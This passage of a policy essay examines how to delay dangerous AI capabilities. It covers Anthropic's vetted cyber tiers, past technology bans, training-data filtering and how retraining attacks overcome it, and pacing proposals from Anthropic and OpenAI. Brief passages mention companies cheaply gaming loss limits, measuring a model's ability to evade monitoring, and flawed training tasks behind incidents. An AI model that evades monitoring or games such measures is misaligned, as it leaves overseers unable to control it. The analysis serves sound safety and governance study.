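Differential access requires somebody to decide who is trustworthy, which has drawbacks even when the decisions are good. Anthropic's current system, which replaced Glasswing's division between partners and everyone else, has three tiers. Security teams, operators of essential services, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the Defense tier. Only organisations can apply for the Red Team tier, whose members may also carry out authorised test attacks. The least restricted tier, Specialized, is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and payments between banks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet this group's members.

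The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports the results of 50 simulated security tasks that Anthropic ran on its Claude Opus 5.5 model. The filters blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users, 46 for the Defense tier and none for the Red Team tier, where the model completed 34, the same number as without filters. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense tier, so they get help with analysing an attack but very little with testing whether one would work.

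Such caution keeps out some attackers but also some legitimate defenders. Independent researchers have found many important flaws, but a skilled newcomer has no track record to show. A small charity or a hospital in a poor country may lack the staff to complete an application. Foreign governments may dislike depending on an American company and American officials for access to their own defences. The chosen companies also gain a commercial advantage, since they can secure their products sooner than rivals.

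LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) explains that members give up some privacy by accepting closer monitoring of their work in return for weaker filters. The monitoring is useful because a vetted organisation can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. But it also gives an AI company a detailed view of its customers' weaknesses, which would be valuable to an intruder.

Anthropic has found a way to avoid some of these choices. Since August 2026, it has let business customers use its strongest model to scan their own code and suggest repairs, but they cannot instruct the model directly, so they cannot ask it for an attack. A developer can safely offer such a service to many more people than it could trust with the model itself. The same approach would suit a DNA-screening company that needs a better list of dangerous sequences but not the means to produce them.

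Giving defenders only the answers they request works less well when they need to explore, because someone investigating an unfamiliar outbreak or a new kind of intrusion does not know in advance what to ask for. Wittmann and his colleagues faced a version of this problem with their research data, which other scientists needed to check the results but which might also have helped someone evade screening. They gave the data to an independent biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see each part. The people deciding have no product to sell, but someone still has to pay them to review applications.

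## Holding back dangerous capabilities

Patches and vaccines reach people slowly, so the fifth premise depends heavily on its other half, that governments and companies can delay dangerous capabilities. They only need to delay them until defences are ready. Forethought thinks restraint should play some part but prefers acceleration, because it provokes less opposition and needs no consensus.

Stopping one developer gains little time without wide agreement. Suppose one company would reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and its closest rival in month 15. Persuading the leader to stop would delay the capability by three months at most, and by less if the leader's staff or investors moved to the rival.

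Nielsen replies that imperfect bans still help. The locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar, but he still benefits from having them. Opponents of nuclear power did not stop it altogether, but he thinks they probably stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, mainly by making them expensive to develop. He leaves open whether that was good for humanity.

Bostrom's worry about a single fatal breach applies only to the most destructive technologies. When harm grows with the number of attackers, as with ordinary hacking tools, keeping a capability from half of them prevents much of the harm.

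### When bans have worked

Sandberg's chapter, *Differential technology development*, reviews attempts to restrict technologies ranging from margarine to nuclear weapons, and finds that none of the bans it examined was completely effective. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or has an obvious use, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are high, and when many regulators, developers or customers have a say.

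Blinding lasers met most of the favourable conditions. In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it was the first such ban on a weapon of military interest since exploding bullets were banned in 1868. Armies had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy, so they gave up little by accepting the ban. Some weapons developers have since turned to lasers that dazzle people, which may partly get round the ban.

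American export controls on encryption in the 1990s met almost none of those conditions. Officials worried about crime and national security, but an encryption program is text that anyone can copy, and online trade created huge demand for it. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Its source code was later printed as a book, which the rules treated more leniently than software, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages back into computers. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000, but they did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many websites fall back on the weak encryption that American companies had once built for export.

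Sandberg's other cases mostly fit the same pattern:

| Restriction | What helped or hindered it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Very little demand | The bans appear to have held |
| Chemical weapons | A treaty with a fairly effective enforcement body | Some governments have used them, but they are much rarer than they could be |
| Online gambling in the United States | Banks and card companies could block payments | Some people evaded the rule, but the market aimed at Americans did not grow |
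| Recreational drugs | High demand and small, hidden producers | Supply continued, while scientific research on the drugs fell sharply |

The drug laws illustrate another of his conclusions, that research and commercial development are easier to stop than the technology itself. Scientists and companies usually work in the open and want to obey the law, whereas criminals are already breaking it. A badly designed restriction can therefore stop people from studying a dangerous technology without stopping others from using it.

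Training a leading AI model meets some of the favourable conditions, because few companies can afford the data centres and chips. Nielsen notes that the United States has used ASML's near-monopoly on advanced chip-making machines to restrict sales to China. But demand for AI is enormous, and a finished model is a file, so anyone who obtains it can copy it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) say that the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Restricting only the leading developers may therefore delay a dangerous capability by about that long.

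### Withholding research money

Governments can also refuse to pay for research without making it illegal. Since 1996 the US Congress has barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin still isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, with money from the company Geron. In 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for work on cell lines that already existed, 61 by Sandberg's count, but not on new ones.

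The work continued on private money, and several states funded it to keep scientists from moving overseas. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. The federal limits probably slowed the field in its early years, since universities depended heavily on NIH grants. They also made alternatives more attractive. In 2006 and 2007 scientists learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells much like embryonic ones, which is what Sandbrink and colleagues call a substitute technology. But the main breakthrough came from Japan, so little of the credit belongs to American policy.

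The US government's pause on certain virus experiments had more effect while it lasted. In 2011 two teams had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and in 2014 several federal laboratories had accidents with dangerous microbes. That October the government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

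The pause halted about 20 NIH-funded projects, but the agency later exempted roughly half, including some that would help scientists test treatments for MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky proposals case by case. By early 2019 the government had allowed the same two teams to resume their bird flu work. The most controversial work mostly stopped for several years before restarting, and there is no sign that much of it moved to private funding.

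Demand probably explains much of the difference. Stem cell research could lead to treatments that companies could sell, while few investors wanted to pay for a more contagious flu virus. The pause also depended on a disputed definition of the research it covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that coronavirus research by the EcoHealth Alliance and its partners in Wuhan fell outside that definition, a decision that critics later attacked. An AI funder that refuses to support "dangerous capabilities" would have the same trouble deciding what to exclude, and companies would have far more reason to pay for the excluded projects than investors had to pay for the flu research.

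### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers can also try to limit what a general-purpose model can do. They usually train it to refuse dangerous requests and filter its inputs and outputs. But refusal training mostly leaves the knowledge in place, and anyone who has the model's weights can remove the filters and retrain it to answer. Earlier attempts to make open-weight models resist retraining usually failed within a few hundred training steps.

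O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge at all by filtering the training text. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text.

1. Software searched every document for terms associated with hazardous biology. About 92 percent of documents in the main training set contained too few to raise concern, and stayed in.
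2. In the strict version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents.
3. In a milder version, they did the same for most of the training. In the last stage, a small language model read the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless.

Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training did.

The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The filtered models showed little of this knowledge but did as well as the unfiltered model in unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood.

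Those 300 million tokens were only about 0.05 percent of the models' original training text, so a well-funded attacker could use far more. A filtered model could also use dangerous information supplied with a question, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped with this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. The models were also weak by commercial standards. The unfiltered one got about half the test questions right, when guessing would get a quarter. A much more capable model might be able to work out some of the missing facts.

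Research published in 2026 suggests that filtering may work better in larger models, though the largest models tested were far smaller than commercial ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered models performed about as well as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

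A developer could keep an unfiltered model for vetted medical laboratories, which need the knowledge that filtering removes. But it would have to pay for extra training and protect the model's weights from theft.

Filtering training data is much less promising against cyberattacks, as the general training behind Claude Mythos Preview suggests. A developer could remove hacking manuals, but a model that can write and repair programs would still have most of the knowledge needed to attack them.

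### Narrow tools instead of general models

Some writers would avoid the problem by building many narrow tools instead of one general system. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of specialised AI services could do the work people expect from a single superintelligent agent. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) goes further and calls for a halt to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under this proposal, companies could still build tools that lacked at least one of these three properties, and limits on computing power would help enforce the rule.

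A narrow tool has few other uses and is also easier to check. The makers of a program that reads X-rays can test it on the one job it does, and a regulator can compare its results with those of doctors.

But general models often do the narrow job better or more cheaply. In 2023 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft found that GPT-4, with carefully designed instructions, beat Google's specialised medical model, Med-PaLM 2, on a standard set of medical tests, with only about a tenth as many calls to the model. Developers can also spread the cost of a general model over more customers. If a specialised tool costs $20 million to develop and 2,000 hospitals buy it, each must contribute $10,000. A general model that costs $2 billion and has 100 million paying users needs only $20 from each. Japan's special-purpose computers lost to ordinary ones for much the same reason.

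Narrow systems still do well where developers have unusual data and a precisely defined result, as with AlphaFold and breast screening. They do worse in open-ended work such as research, which combines reading, coding and planning. In many of the most valuable fields, supporters of narrow AI would therefore need to subsidise it or ban general models, and a ban would face all the difficulties in Sandberg's survey. Companies already offer narrow services that run on general models, such as Anthropic's code scanner. This limits what customers can do, but somebody still has to build the general model and keep it secure.

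### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI progress.

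Anthropic also raised the idea of a global mechanism for slowing AI. It said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and credibly showed that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company was sincere, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But he thinks developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. Anthropic therefore delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes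 him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect its weights better.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

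The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model for their own estimates in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

| Restraint | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimates |
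|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | None |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| Longer wait after every new model | With 60 to 90 days, about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | With 60 days, superintelligence 126 days later |

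Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. Even so, a six-week delay achieves very little, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime and the company can use the results once pretraining begins. The waiting periods achieve more because they apply to each new model, and a delay in one generation also delays the research that leads to the next. Research still continues during them, though, because a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

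A delay of two or three days is almost nothing compared with the three months that companies typically take to patch an exploited flaw. But this estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and Anthropic's stated aim was to make its own next model safer. If the extra weeks prevent someone from stealing the model's weights, they could be worth far more than the delay. Outsiders can judge this only if Anthropic reports what it improved.

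The waiting period also comes closer to steering by sector than the training delay does. During those 14 days, Anthropic can still use the new model to find software flaws or study vaccines, while keeping it out of the research most likely to speed up AI as a whole.

Critics want a much greater slowdown than Amodei proposes. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Their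 disagreement with Amodei is largely about how soon developers could learn to make superintelligent AI safe. A modest national slowdown might be enough if that takes a year or two, but not if it takes ten.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Any such agreement needs a common measure of intelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

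After pretraining, a language model can assign a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. If it improved to one fifth, its perplexity would fall to 5, so lower is better.

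Companies would agree not to go below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This has an advantage over limiting computing power, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of it. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this point, but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Pachocki also published OpenAI's perplexity figures, even though competitors can use them to judge the company's progress.

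Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes them.

- **It misses later training.** After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful work on tasks such as coding. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first.
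- **Companies could cheat cheaply.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker.
- **It could encourage riskier training.** Companies that reached the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

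The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is a serious objection to using perplexity alone. Kaplan suggests also tracking the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. More measures would make cheating harder but would also give companies more to disagree about. Pachocki presents perplexity as a first step towards shared standards, and Kaplan understands that OpenAI's limits also involve other measurements. The two companies' positions are therefore closer than the criticism suggests.

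Limits based on these general measures would slow helpful and harmful uses alike, as a tax on computing power would. They would therefore change the order in which defences and dangerous capabilities arrive only if defenders kept working in the meantime.

### Limits that change as people learn

There is also a theoretical case for limits that regulators revise as they learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be safe or harmful. People learn which it is by using it more widely, and sometimes just by waiting for side effects to appear. Wider use is risky because nobody can reverse it, while waiting postpones the benefits. The company is keener to go ahead than society is, because it bears less of the harm or gets more of the gain.

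A simple example shows why the company may move too fast. Suppose a technology has a 60 percent chance of being safe. In each of two years, full use brings society a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 12 if it is not, but the company bears only half of any loss. Waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is safe.

| Choice | Expected value to society | Expected value to the company |
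|---|---|---|
| Start now | 2 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12) = 2.4 | 2 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6) = 7.2 |
| Wait a year, then start only if safe | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

Society does better by waiting, but the company prefers to start now. A regulator can solve this by banning use in the first year and lifting the ban if the technology proves safe. If a small trial would also produce useful information, the regulator could allow one.

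Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would itself scale up the technology, given what it knows, and sets that speed as the maximum. They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company has learned privately. If a company that is keener than society to scale up still goes slower than the limit, it has probably learned of a danger, and society benefits from its caution.

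They also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one a regulator would still want to follow at every later stage, so it does not depend on officials keeping a promise they have come to regret. The same approach works if waiting also gives people time to build defences, as in the fifth premise.

OpenAI's proposal is adaptive in this sense, since each limit would rise when companies could monitor their models better. Amodei's legislation would also be adaptive, because an agency could lengthen the waiting period. The theory gives less support to a fixed wait of 14 days, or to any permanent cap.

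Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim to know where the limits should be now. They think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. They also leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. Their model has only one company and one regulator, so it does not cover the case where a company that obeys the limit loses ground to a rival that ignores it.
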